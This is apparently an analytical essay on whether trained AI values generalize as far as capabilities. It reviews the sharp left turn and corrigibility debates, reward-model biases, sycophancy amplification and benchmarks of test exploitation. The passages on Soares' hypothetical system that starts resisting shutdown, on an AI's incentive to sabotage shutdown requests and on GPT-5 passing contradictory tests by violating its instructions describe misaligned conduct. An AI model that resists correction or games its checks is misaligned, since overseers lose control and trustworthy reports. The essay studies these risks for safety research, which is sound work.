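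Matt Stichter defends the skill model in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (2016). He argues that skill and virtue seem to differ because we judge the performance when we assess skill, but the performer when we assess virtue. A surgeon who botches an operation on purpose may have excellent technique, but is still a bad surgeon, because a good one is committed to what surgery is for. In Stichter's view, the moral virtues are skills that include this commitment to their ends.

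His reply may save the skill model, but it helps the argument about AI less, because "ethics as a skill" now covers both the ability to tell what is right and the disposition to use that ability. The evidence that models generalize well is mostly evidence about ability, and a model, like Foot's speller, can keep an ability without acting on it. Reblitz-Richardson found a single direction in OLMo-3's activity that controlled whether it refused harmful requests. Removing that direction cut refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgement score, which was 0.73 with the direction and 0.75 without it.

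A defender can answer that every capability needs a disposition to use it. A model fresh from pretraining may respond to a mathematics question by writing more questions. Further training makes it try to answer, and it then tries on topics that the training never covered. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* similarly treats the disposition to do philosophy well, including ethics, as one more problem of getting a model to use an ability it has. But the essay also calls disposition the biggest concern, since the capability will probably come by default, and warns that ethics may be unusually hard to evaluate. So the willingness to use an ability can generalize widely, but whether it does so for ethics depends on what training has taught the model to be willing to do.

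### Pointing to a concept the model already has

If a model already understands fairness, training only has to pick it out as the intended concept rather than teach it from scratch. Suppose the model has 1,024 concepts that might be the intended one, and each training example rules out half of those that remain. Ten examples then leave only one. Millidge argues more generally that values are fairly simple and that models learn them with almost no extra training, because people write about them so much.

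Research on internal representations gives this some support. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing work by the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes how comparing examples with and without a trait, such as sycophancy, gives researchers something like a dial for increasing or decreasing it. They can therefore access some concepts already inside a model instead of having to build them, though Qureshi cautions that the dial does not capture a model's full conception of an idea as complex as evil.

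But human text also teaches concepts that compete with the intended one. Text that teaches a model what fairness is also teaches it what makes a customer feel fairly treated, what company policy permits and what a rater would approve of. More examples do not help if two of these concepts fit all of them, as with the coin and the end of the level. *Will capabilities generalise more* gives the example of a model that admits to hating dogs, then denies having admitted it and is penalized for the lie. The model might learn to be honest, but it might instead learn to be honest only where a human would lie, or something stranger.

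In hard moral cases, a model may have no single concept for training to draw on. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports that models represent six moral categories, including care, fairness and loyalty, as related but distinct directions. When two of them conflict in a dilemma, the model represents the tension between them rather than a settled verdict. Training then has to teach the model how to weigh loyalty against fairness, and a few examples may not be enough.

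In most of the scenarios in *Principled Under Pressure*, following the stated rule is also the right thing to do. To separate the two, Reblitz-Richardson wrote others in which waiting for a required approval harms someone who isn't present. Reasoning about the stakes still moved OLMo-3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B towards following the rule and away from protecting that person. Their good conduct in the original scenarios therefore came more from respect for rules than from concern for people.

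Lazar's group found a similar pattern when users asked for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate whether or not the rule deserved respect, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the difference. Lazar attributes this to training rather than a lack of ability. That is encouraging, because developers can change the training, but it also means that even when a model already has the relevant concepts, it still needs training examples on which rival generalizations disagree.

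### Do values carry over as far as understanding?

Even if a model has learned the right concept in training, it still has to act on it in situations far from the training examples. Byrnes points out that the optimistic argument is conditional. If a system is robustly motivated to be helpful or harmless, that motivation can guide it in a wide variety of situations. Critics doubt that the motivation is robust, but most of them don't dispute the claim about understanding. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, for instance, denies that the main obstacle is models misunderstanding what their supervisors want.

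Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested how consistently models behave. They put nine large models in three agent roles, each with a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but has been told to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario without changing anything morally relevant, and ran each version 100 times at each of five levels of stakes. In the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model took the action by 99 percentage points. Good results in one role did not predict good results in another. On a combined 0-to-1 score for coherent conduct, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 0.99 on the chemical leak and 0.21 on a question about a bank's data policy.

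This seems to contradict the claim that values generalize as far as understanding does, since Lazar's group found that models' grasp of the relevant features stayed stable under similar changes. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different cases. Libert and colleagues note that rewording also affects models' scores on capability tests, so the inconsistency is not unique to values. And when both actions are defensible, a model that switches between them does not necessarily have bad values.

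Some failures happened even when the right choice was clear. In the data-policy scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept disclosing details after the legal team had warned of errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It applied a good value, transparency, in a situation that required something else.

The most direct comparison of understanding with preference comes from Lazar's own group. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each running from the least to the most desirable version of the same thing. Models ranked the statements within a set as expected about 97% of the time. The researchers then had models choose between each statement and various unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the more desirable it is. On this measure, the best models scored between 70% and 80%, and a model with only pretraining scored 10%.

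Value training had evidently made the models' preferences far more coherent, but mainly for statements close to the subjects of that training. Lazar's explanation, which his group has yet to test, is that training brings out one consistent character from the many that a model learns in pretraining, and that this character weakens in unfamiliar situations. If so, a model could understand a new situation well and still not apply its trained values.

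## The argument that values generalize worse than capabilities

If trained values weaken in unfamiliar situations while understanding does not, a system could become more capable and less trustworthy at the same time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted this outcome in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). In his summary, capabilities generalize further than alignment, the match between what a system favours and what its developers intend.

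### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. He predicts that its good behavior will then prove shallow, and he calls this the "sharp left turn". The AI would not need to redesign itself for this to happen, since humans are far more capable than chimpanzees without being able to redesign their own brains.

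Soares argues that good capabilities form an "attractor well", a state that many different starting points lead to. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, and a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies many facts about combining bags of apples. But the well has a "free parameter", the goal the system pursues, and he sees no equally strong pull towards the goal its developers prefer.

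Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company that trains a system in games and simulations. One technique stops the system from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and another gets it to accept being shut down. Both work in training. After the turn, the system still avoids wishful thinking, because accurate expectations help with any goal. But it starts to resist shutdown, because it can achieve very little once it is off. Soares therefore thinks that values fail to keep up with capabilities, and also that greater capability gives a system reasons to get around what its training taught.

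This is a prediction about one very large shift, so it has little bearing on an assistant that moves from chat to customer accounts. Soares expects systems to do better on measures of alignment before the turn, which he thinks will create a false sense of security. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, makes a more testable case in *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an August 2026 essay he wrote at Goodfire AI. Its two main premises describe processes that should already affect current systems.

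### Almost any training favours general ability

Training lowers a number called the loss, which measures how far a model falls short of what the training procedure rewards. Bushnaq argues that developers never know exactly what their procedure rewards, because labels contain mistakes, programs contain bugs and models find strategies nobody considered. General ability tends to improve anyway. If a developer meant to train a model on weather records but loaded the Spanish Wikipedia by accident, the model would learn less about the weather than planned, but it would still learn other things. Similarly, a model needs skill to cheat a good checker, so learning to cheat can also make it more capable.

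A particular set of values, by contrast, lowers the loss only if the developers designed the loss to favour it. Human ratings may reward agreeableness more than sincerity. Training on ten million calculus problems may favour a model that just solves them over one that also uses computation to assess whether it should.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a training run has 100 tasks. Better reasoning helps in 95 of them and hurts in 5, a net advantage of 90. Sincerity helps in 6, hurts in 4 and makes no difference in the other 90, a net advantage of 2. Now suppose that, for each trait, scoring errors reverse the effect in two of the tasks where it helped. The net advantage of reasoning falls to 86, but sincerity has a net disadvantage of 2, so training pushes against it.

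The comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets general ability against particular values. In the weather example, the skill that the developer wanted did not develop. Mislabelled examples of refunds can teach an assistant the wrong refund rules as easily as the wrong idea of fairness. The premise therefore gives no direct reason to expect a given skill to generalize better than a given value. It matters mainly because a generally capable system can acquire a missing skill later, for instance by reading the refund policy. It can also read the company's code of ethics, but knowing the code will not by itself make the assistant inclined to follow it.

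Experiments with random rewards test an extreme version of the premise. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when researchers rewarded correct answers. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics competition.

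Qwen may have been trained on the older test, MATH-500. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with these rewards gets the model to retrieve stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a broader explanation, that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour if the starting model already produces some. In both explanations, the rewards bring out something the model already had.

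This supports the premise only weakly. The failures with Llama and OLMo2 don't refute it either, because random rewards, unlike the Spanish Wikipedia, contain nothing to learn. The experiments also measured mathematics but not values, so they tested only half of the comparison.

If training can bring out existing abilities so easily, perhaps it can do the same for values the model already has concepts for. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts that this works fairly easily for "helpful" and "harmless", but calls it a risky basis for a safety plan because the theory behind it explains only part of how models behave.

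Values also depend on the same knowledge of the world as capabilities, so they can improve as that knowledge grows. An assistant that tries to pay customers what they are owed will do so more reliably as it learns about contracts, fraud and the ways people describe their problems. But the same knowledge would make an assistant just as effective at pursuing a proxy goal, so it helps only if training has already instilled the right values.

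Bushnaq may also overstate how thoroughly training removes values that slightly reduce reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that a mildly harmful proxy can survive when training stops within some tolerance of the best score. By the same reasoning, a good value can survive if it reduces reward very little. For example, a model that briefly considers whether a task is worthwhile before solving it may lose almost no reward.

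### Which mistakes get corrected

Bushnaq's other premise is that capable systems correct flaws in their abilities but not in their values. Suppose most logarithm problems in a model's training happened to have answers beginning with 2, so the model learned to expect that digit. Later, this habit leads it to use a wrong logarithm in a program that simulates a suspension bridge in a storm. The results make no sense, so the model looks for the error, finds it and overrides the habit. It has a reason to do this whatever its goals are.

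Suppose the training data was meant to teach kindness, but raters also rewarded flattery. The model learns to prefer seeming nice and making people dependent on it. It may detect this preference in itself, but no failed simulation shows that the preference is wrong. It can judge the preference only by its other preferences, so it might drop the flattery, drop the kindness or combine them into something new.

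Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2022. He argued that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs, but not at goals that fit the training cases and go wrong elsewhere (quoted in Byrnes's review *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*).

The argument combines a claim about information with a claim about motive. The first claim, that the world reveals errors of ability but not errors of value, is only partly true. Some value failures are easy to see, as when customers complain that a refund hasn't arrived. Many failures of skill are hard to see. Byrnes notes that chess and formal mathematics have perfect external judges, while law, military strategy and running a business do not. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that models seem to barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing.

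A system may not correct its narrow skills when nothing shows it that it has failed, so it can keep working without getting better. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. The models could test each draft and decide when to stop. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in all of their runs, while GPT-4o, an older model, did so in only one of nine. When Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's runs to 101 rounds, the model kept adding material such as frameworks for calming a crisis and had no way to recognize diminishing returns.

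People can make progress without an external judge by checking whether their ideas are consistent. Mathematicians did this for centuries before they had software to check proofs. The same check could expose conflicts among a system's values, such as a habit of being honest only with polite customers. But consistency is a weaker guide to values than to facts, because many different sets of values are consistent. For example, a model that flatters some people could become consistent by flattering everyone.

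The claim about motive is harder to answer. Suppose an assistant's goal is to close cases fast. It learns from complaints that customers have not received their money, but that is not a failure by its own standard. If complaints reopen cases, it has a reason to prevent complaints, which it could do by paying refunds or by making it harder to complain. But a mistake with the refund software hinders it whether its goal is to help customers or to close cases fast. So even when errors in its values and errors in its abilities are equally visible, the system has a more dependable reason to fix the errors in its abilities.

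During training, developers can supply the missing pressure by scoring conduct. A low score for dishonesty changes a network as effectively as a low score for bad arithmetic. But the pressure lasts only as long as the scoring, and it works only if the scores are right. Bushnaq expects that any mismatch will persist if it remains when supervision ends or when a system finds a way around it.

### A model that wants to be corrected

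Bushnaq grants that a model might want to have the values its trainers intended. But trainers would first have to instil that wish, and it would have to be strong enough to dominate the model's decisions.

Paul Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, argues that imperfect corrigibility is enough. A corrigible system helps people find and fix its mistakes and stay in control of it. Even if such a system knows its overseer's preferences only roughly, it knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better. Systems with many different initial flaws would therefore move towards the same acceptable result, which Christiano calls a "broad basin of attraction". Greater capability would help, because a smarter system can better predict what its overseer would object to. If he is right, values have the kind of attractor that Soares says they lack.

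An AI's wish to be corrected must be stronger if it competes with the AI's other goals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that an AI cannot achieve its goals when shut down, so an ordinary goal gives it an incentive to ignore or sabotage a shutdown request. As an invented example, suppose an assistant expects to achieve 10 units of its current goal if left alone and 4 if corrected, and it also values being corrected at 8 units. It accepts correction, because 4 + 8 is more than 10. If it becomes ten times as effective at its goal but still values being corrected at 8 units, it resists, because 40 + 8 is less than 100.

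Christiano's design is meant to avoid this trade-off. His agent switches off because the overseer wants it to at that moment, without weighing the request against a long-term goal. He warns that if a system accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values, a slight difference in those values could turn the two into adversaries. He also says that his argument applies mostly to situations like those in training. He sets aside whether the system's predictions of its overseer stay accurate in other situations, which is what the dispute about generalization concerns.

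Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that the wish would survive later shifts. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see, but the ship must later withstand an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare it, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks that AI developers lack a comparable theory and that adding training examples against a bad behaviour may hide its cause without removing it.

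One of his examples is a person who behaves well by seeking the approval of an imagined mentor. Once the person knows the mentor well enough to see their blind spots, the person can do things the mentor would not notice but would disapprove of on reflection. An AI might change in the same way when its model of its overseer improves. Christiano expects better prediction of the overseer to make a system safer, but in this example it makes the system less safe.

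Gillen concludes that this way of building advanced AI is almost certain to fail. He bases the estimate on counting the flaws that testing would miss in imagined designs, and he acknowledges that searching for flaws can exaggerate the risk. The ship analogy is a good reason to think tests can miss important problems, but it cannot show how many remain or how serious they are.

In the discussion below the essay, a reader asks why a model could not notice a developing problem and report it while the model still wants to be corrected. Gillen agrees this is possible but expects most such changes to be quick, as when people stop endorsing a habit the moment they examine it. The reader answers that people often lose their religion in stages, over a long period of doubt. Gillen accepts the comparison and likens developers to the pastor who tries to intervene. A slow change would give developers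 time to act, but only if the model told them about its doubts or they could otherwise detect those doubts.

### The analogy with human evolution

Soares, Yudkowsky and Bushnaq all use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, and it left humans with appetites that helped them do so in their ancestral environment. Human abilities also worked far outside that environment, even for landing on the Moon. But people did not make passing on their genes their goal, and they invented contraception. Bushnaq adds that people who get a rush of adrenaline in a mathematics exam try to calm it because they want to pass, but they do not make a similar effort to make sexual desire serve reproduction again.

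Quintin Pope replied in 2023 that the causes were specific to evolution. Natural selection adjusts genes only once per generation, while a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes more than a billion. In most species, death erases nearly all of that learning. Once humans could pass much of it on through culture, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI developers do not routinely discard billions of learning steps for each adjustment they make, so in Pope's view they have no comparable source of sudden gains.

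Pope also denies that human values are an example of failure after training. Each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than one trained model moved to a new environment. This is a good objection to treating contraception as evidence about distribution shift, but it doesn't undermine Bushnaq's premises, because neither depends on evolution.

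Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training and replaces it with a story about a designer called Ev. Ev gives humans a learning algorithm and a set of innate drives, tests them in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, then leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring video-game worlds and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Other writers argue that Ev should be pleased, since humans have survived and most still want children. Byrnes answers that the story doesn't settle what Ev wanted, but she would certainly be surprised.

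Byrnes reconciles the two camps by noting that AI developers, unlike Ev, can watch their systems and intervene. He describes open-ended progress as a cycle of generating ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them. If people take part in each round, they can give feedback on each new option as it appears. Millidge's case that values generalize further is then plausible, because people can often judge an outcome they could not have brought about. If an AI runs the cycle alone, it keeps discovering options that nobody considered in training, and so creates its own distribution shift. It can still improve its abilities by learning from facts and failed plans, but nobody is there to correct its values. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic because he expects developers to build systems that run the cycle alone.

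When he wrote the review, Byrnes thought public models could not do this to any significant degree. Coding agents now can, at least in a narrow field. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 5 improve programs without human help over 15 sessions, each starting from the code that the last one saved. On one circle-packing problem, the agents' best solutions beat those of AlphaEvolve, an earlier system built for such discoveries. But the agents could score their own programs on sample data, and the experimenters restored the agents' written values and safety rules before every session.

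### What experiments could settle

The argument concerns the particular values that trainers intended, so it doesn't depend on whether facts alone could ever prove a set of values mistaken. That question is philosophical, and experiments on AI will not answer it. But both of Bushnaq's premises about how training and correction work are empirical.

Researchers could test the premise about training by training copies of one model on many different reward signals, some deliberately flawed, and then measuring skills and values that none of the signals targeted. Bushnaq's view predicts that general ability would rise under most of the signals, while values would vary widely between copies. The experiment should also measure particular skills, such as applying one company's refund rules. If those varied as much as the values did, the important difference would be between general and particular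 traits rather than between capabilities and values.

Researchers could test the premise about self-correction by planting errors in a model. They could teach it both the false rule about logarithms and a habit of flattery, check that the two were equally strong, and then let it work on long tasks with a memory but no further value training. They could also vary whether the model could see the consequences of each error. If the logarithm error disappeared but the flattery persisted even when its harm was obvious, that would support the claim about motive. Repeating the test with models trained to seek correction, at several levels of capability, would show how strong the wish to be corrected has to be for self-correction to work.

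Existing work only partly provides such a test. In Stroganov's experiment, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models and remained stable through more than 100 revisions. That is reassuring if the starting values are good, but if Bushnaq's premise is right, bad values would be just as stable. The experiment also included no deliberate flaw for the models to correct, and it measured the content of the prompts rather than the models' behavior.

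Liang and colleagues also let agents revise their own value statements, which concerned working style more than ethics. One set, for example, favoured bold changes over safe ones. When the statements were fixed, agents told to be bold scored higher than agents given no values, and agents told to be conservative scored lower. When agents could edit the statements, those given the best-performing values scored lower than before and those given the worst-performing values scored higher, so the differences narrowed. This may be because the agents drifted towards the underlying model's usual way of working.

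Soares's prediction about a sudden leap is harder to test in advance. He says that a better technical understanding of intelligence, or seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, could change his mind. But he expects to recognize those thresholds only when he sees them, so even impressive progress by AI that behaves well would not clearly count against his prediction.

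## Whether reward signals for values carry more false proxies

Bushnaq's argument assumes that reward signals often favour something other than the value their designers intended. Signals used to train capabilities have flaws too, so this assumption can explain why values would generalize worse only if the signals for values are more flawed. Most measurements of such flaws are of reward models and the human ratings used to train them.

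### How comparisons teach a spurious feature

Take two answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and let d be the difference between their features, preferred minus rejected. It has a core part, such as the difference in quality, and a spurious part, such as the difference in length. In the simplified version of DPO that Moya and colleagues analyse, a model with feature weights w puts the preferred answer ahead by w·d. Training minimizes the average over all pairs of a logistic loss:

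loss = −log σ(β w·d)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same loss, without the constant β, as the typical one for training a reward model. The loss keeps falling as the preferred answer gets further ahead, so training widens the gap even on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

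Each pair pushes the weights by β(1 − σ(β w·d))d. At the start w is zero, and the factor 1 − σ is one half for every pair. The average push is then (β/2)μ, where μ is the average of d. If preferred answers are longer on average, length starts gaining weight from the first step. As the weights grow, the push weakens on pairs that the model ranks correctly. While the gaps stay small, 1 − σ(x) is close to 1/2 − x/4, so the average push becomes

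(β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σw

where Σ is again the matrix of average products of the differences. The weights settle when this expression is zero, which gives Σw = (2/β)μ, the equation behind the earlier refund example.

The solution is easiest to read with one core feature and one spurious feature. Suppose both differences have a variance of 1 around their averages, μ_c and μ_s, and a correlation of ρ with each other. Up to a common factor, the weights are

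w_c = (μ_c − ρμ_s)/(1 − ρ²) and w_s = (μ_s − ρμ_c)/(1 − ρ²)

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) identifies two possible sources of reliance on length. One is a mean spurious difference, meaning that preferred answers are longer on average, so μ_s is above zero. The other is a correlation between the spurious and core differences, which gives length some of the predictive power of quality.

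The two sources can work against each other. The quantity μ_s − ρμ_c is roughly how much longer the winner tends to be when two answers are equally good. If raters choose by quality alone, apart from random slips, the quantity is about zero, and length gets almost no weight even if good answers are usually long. If winners are not longer than losers on average but length and quality are positively correlated, the weight on length is negative, because winners are shorter than their quality would predict. In the refund example, length gained weight because the better answer was usually longer, even when it was only slightly better.

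### A numerical example

Suppose preferred answers are on average 0.4 higher in quality and 0.3 higher in length, and that quality and length each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.2. Quality then gets a weight of (0.4 − 0.2 × 0.3)/0.96, or about 0.35, and length gets (0.3 − 0.2 × 0.4)/0.96, or about 0.23. Using Σ instead of these variances and this correlation would shrink both weights by the same factor, so no ranking would change. Without the correlation, length would have a weight of 0.30.

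If an answer is one unit worse in substance than another but two units longer, the model scores it about 0.1 higher (−0.35 + 2 × 0.23).

If the differences follow a normal distribution, the trained model agrees with the raters on 67.7% of pairs like those in training, while a model that used only quality would agree on 65.5%. If preferred answers in a new setting are shorter by 0.3 on average and nothing else changes, the quality-only model still agrees on 65.5%, but the trained model agrees on only 56.3%. Relying on length therefore raises agreement by about 2 points in training and lowers it by about 9 after the shift.

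Moya and colleagues explain why more data from the same source does not help by splitting the loss of performance in a new setting into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from having a limited sample, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of pairs. The shift term is the gap between the best weights for the new setting and the best weights for the training data, and it does not depend on the number of pairs. In the example, the average length difference of 0.3 can be estimated to within about 0.1 from 100 pairs and to within about 0.01 from 10,000. The larger sample makes it more certain that the model will give length a weight of about 0.23.

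Relying on length does no harm as long as length keeps its old relation to quality, but performance can suffer if that relation disappears, even without reversing. In the group's hotel experiment, accuracy fell from 92% to 74% when the researchers removed the link between a hotel's merits and the irrelevant details.

The equation treats values and skills alike, so the comparison between them depends on whether the winning answer tends to have more of some irrelevant feature when two answers are about equally good. Researchers can measure this tendency.

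### What raters and reward models favour

Earlier studies found that raters tend to prefer longer answers, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) note in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. This correlation is weak evidence of bias, because longer answers may contain more of what people need. A better test uses pairs of answers that differ in length and little else.

Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by having a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature. Overall, four reward models and three commercial language models used as judges disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

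The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the models disagreed with people least on this feature. They disagreed most on jargon and vagueness, where they went against the majority more than half the time. They chose the flattering answer about as often as people did, or about 50% of the time, while the commercial judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. This matters because developers increasingly use language models as judges in place of human raters.

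The training data contained milder versions of some of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the four reward models' training data, when only one answer had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning averaged +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people. So a reward model can strongly favor a feature that its training labels favor only slightly, even when people mildly dislike that feature in isolation.

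The rewriting may have made some answers worse in other ways, which could explain why people disliked them. But that drop in quality should have lowered the reward models' scores too.

Reward models show a similar weakness on real comparisons. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) took comparisons from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and selected those in which people had preferred the shorter or plainer answer. Five reward models picked that answer only 32.8% of the time on average (range 20% to 51%). Because the researchers selected only such pairs, this is a stress test, not an estimate of ordinary accuracy. But these pairs could become common in a new setting, such as when an assistant moves from conversation to work that calls for short messages.

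The same researchers used the weakest of the five reward models to train two small language models. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words for one model and from 301 to 318 for the other. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as an independent judge, rated both models' answers slightly higher in quality after training, but also found more verbosity and sycophancy. Training therefore taught the models some of the intended feature along with some of the false proxies, as the equation predicts.

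### Biases on questions with known answers

Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can leave it with a preference for short ones, which is also a false proxy for quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics and general knowledge, where they could compare the scores with correct answers. The oldest model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, penalized wordiness so much that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

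All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was the one that expressed uncertainty. The models also favored a user's wrong suggestion on 24% to 63% of the questions they otherwise judged correctly, depending on the model.

Other proxies are less obvious. *One Bias After Another* reports that each reward model gave systematically higher or lower scores to text in the style of particular language models, and that an option's position in a list affected its score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) covers paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

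Some proxies become apparent only after developers suppress a better-known one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) added a length penalty to the training of a small Llama model. The model's answers got shorter, but it expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels. Any list of known biases is therefore probably incomplete.

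### How optimization magnifies a bias

A biased reward model does more damage the more strongly training optimizes for its scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive this effect for an idealized form of RLHF in which training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(kr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and k is how strongly training optimizes for reward.

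Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. With k = 0.2, the share of agreeing answers rises to 34%. With k = 1 it rises to 0.3e/(0.3e + 0.7), or 54%, and with k = 2 to 76%. A model that never agreed with the claim would still never agree, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The danger is greater on questions where the model already gives both answers.

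A reward model can cause this problem even if it favours correction on average. Suppose corrections always score 5, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and 10% score 10, for an average of 1. A system that generates four answers and returns the highest-scoring one will agree with the false claim about 12% of the time, down from 30% with a single answer. But if it generates 64 answers, it will agree 86% of the time, because at least one of them will usually be an agreeing answer that scores 10. Testing a reward model with only a few answers per question can therefore miss a problem that appears when the system generates many.

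Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. Developers can limit the damage by optimizing less, but then the model also learns less of what the reward model gets right.

### Flaws in automatic checks

Flattery does not help a program pass a unit test, but other tricks can. Suppose a company tests a refund program on three past orders. A program that only stores the three expected refunds would pass, so a reward for passing would reinforce storing answers as much as calculating them.

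Unit tests often miss errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) reports that models' measured pass rates on HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, fell by as much as 29% when the number of tests was increased by a factor of 80. Tests can also be too narrow. In 2024, OpenAI had programmers review a sample of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software problems, and they flagged 61% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions.

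Random test errors mostly slow learning down. If correct programs pass 90% of the time and wrong ones pass 10% of the time, writing correct programs still earns more reward. An error becomes a false proxy when the model can exploit it. A program that detects the tests and returns stored answers might pass every time, earning more than a correct program that the tests reject one time in ten. Tests that are too narrow can therefore make cheating more attractive by lowering the reward for correct programs.

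Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini measured how readily models exploit tests in *ImpossibleBench* (2025). They altered the unit tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the tasks in one version based on real software projects. A reward for passing those tests would have reinforced this behaviour. The experiment tested finished models, so it cannot show which part of their training produced the behaviour.

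Researchers have also improved scores with rewards that were plainly wrong. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the source of the random-reward experiments described earlier, also reports that rewarding answers that matched an incorrect solution raised the Qwen model's mathematics score by 24.1 percentage points, and that rewarding any answer in the required format raised it by 13.8. Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to a limit that the training algorithm places on each update, which favours answers the model already tends to give. Qwen may have been familiar with the test, so these gains are poor evidence of how skills develop, but they do show that scores can rise under an unsound reward signal, even in mathematics.

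Proof checkers come closest to a reward signal without false proxies. In a system such as Lean, the user writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. A proof with an invalid step fails, however long or confidently written it is. A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, unless the kernel has a bug or someone has added a false axiom.

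The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what its author meant. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers so that 2 − 3 equals 0. An author who forgets this may write a theorem that is much easier than the intended one, and a model can earn full reward by proving it. Having a mathematician check the statement beforehand removes most of this risk, but if the model also translates the problem into Lean, someone still has to judge whether the translation is faithful.

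### Checkable or judged

The cleanest signals in these examples come from mechanical checks, and the most varied biases come from human raters and reward models. Perhaps the important divide is between checkable and judged signals, whatever they teach. Values and capabilities both occur on each side of it:

| | Checkable | Judged |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Proving a formal theorem. False proxy: exploiting a badly stated theorem | Writing good prose. False proxies: lists, jargon, length |
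| Value | Citing real sources. False proxy: citing real works that do not support the claim | Treating a customer fairly. False proxies: politeness, agreement, confidence |

The most useful evidence comes from subjects such as mathematics, where either a check against known answers or a judge, such as a reward model, can supply the signal. An answer key gives a correct result full marks regardless of how confident the answer sounds or what the user suggested. The reward models in *One Bias After Another* were sensitive to both on questions with the same kind of correct answer. Yang and colleagues treat length and sycophancy as problems for reward models in both mathematics and open-ended dialogue, and propose the same method for both. Using a judge instead of a check can therefore introduce false proxies even when the signal is for a skill.

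Honesty about uncertainty is a value for which the comparison also works. Suppose an assistant states a probability q that its answer is right. It loses (1 − q)² points if the answer is right and q² points if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, its expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

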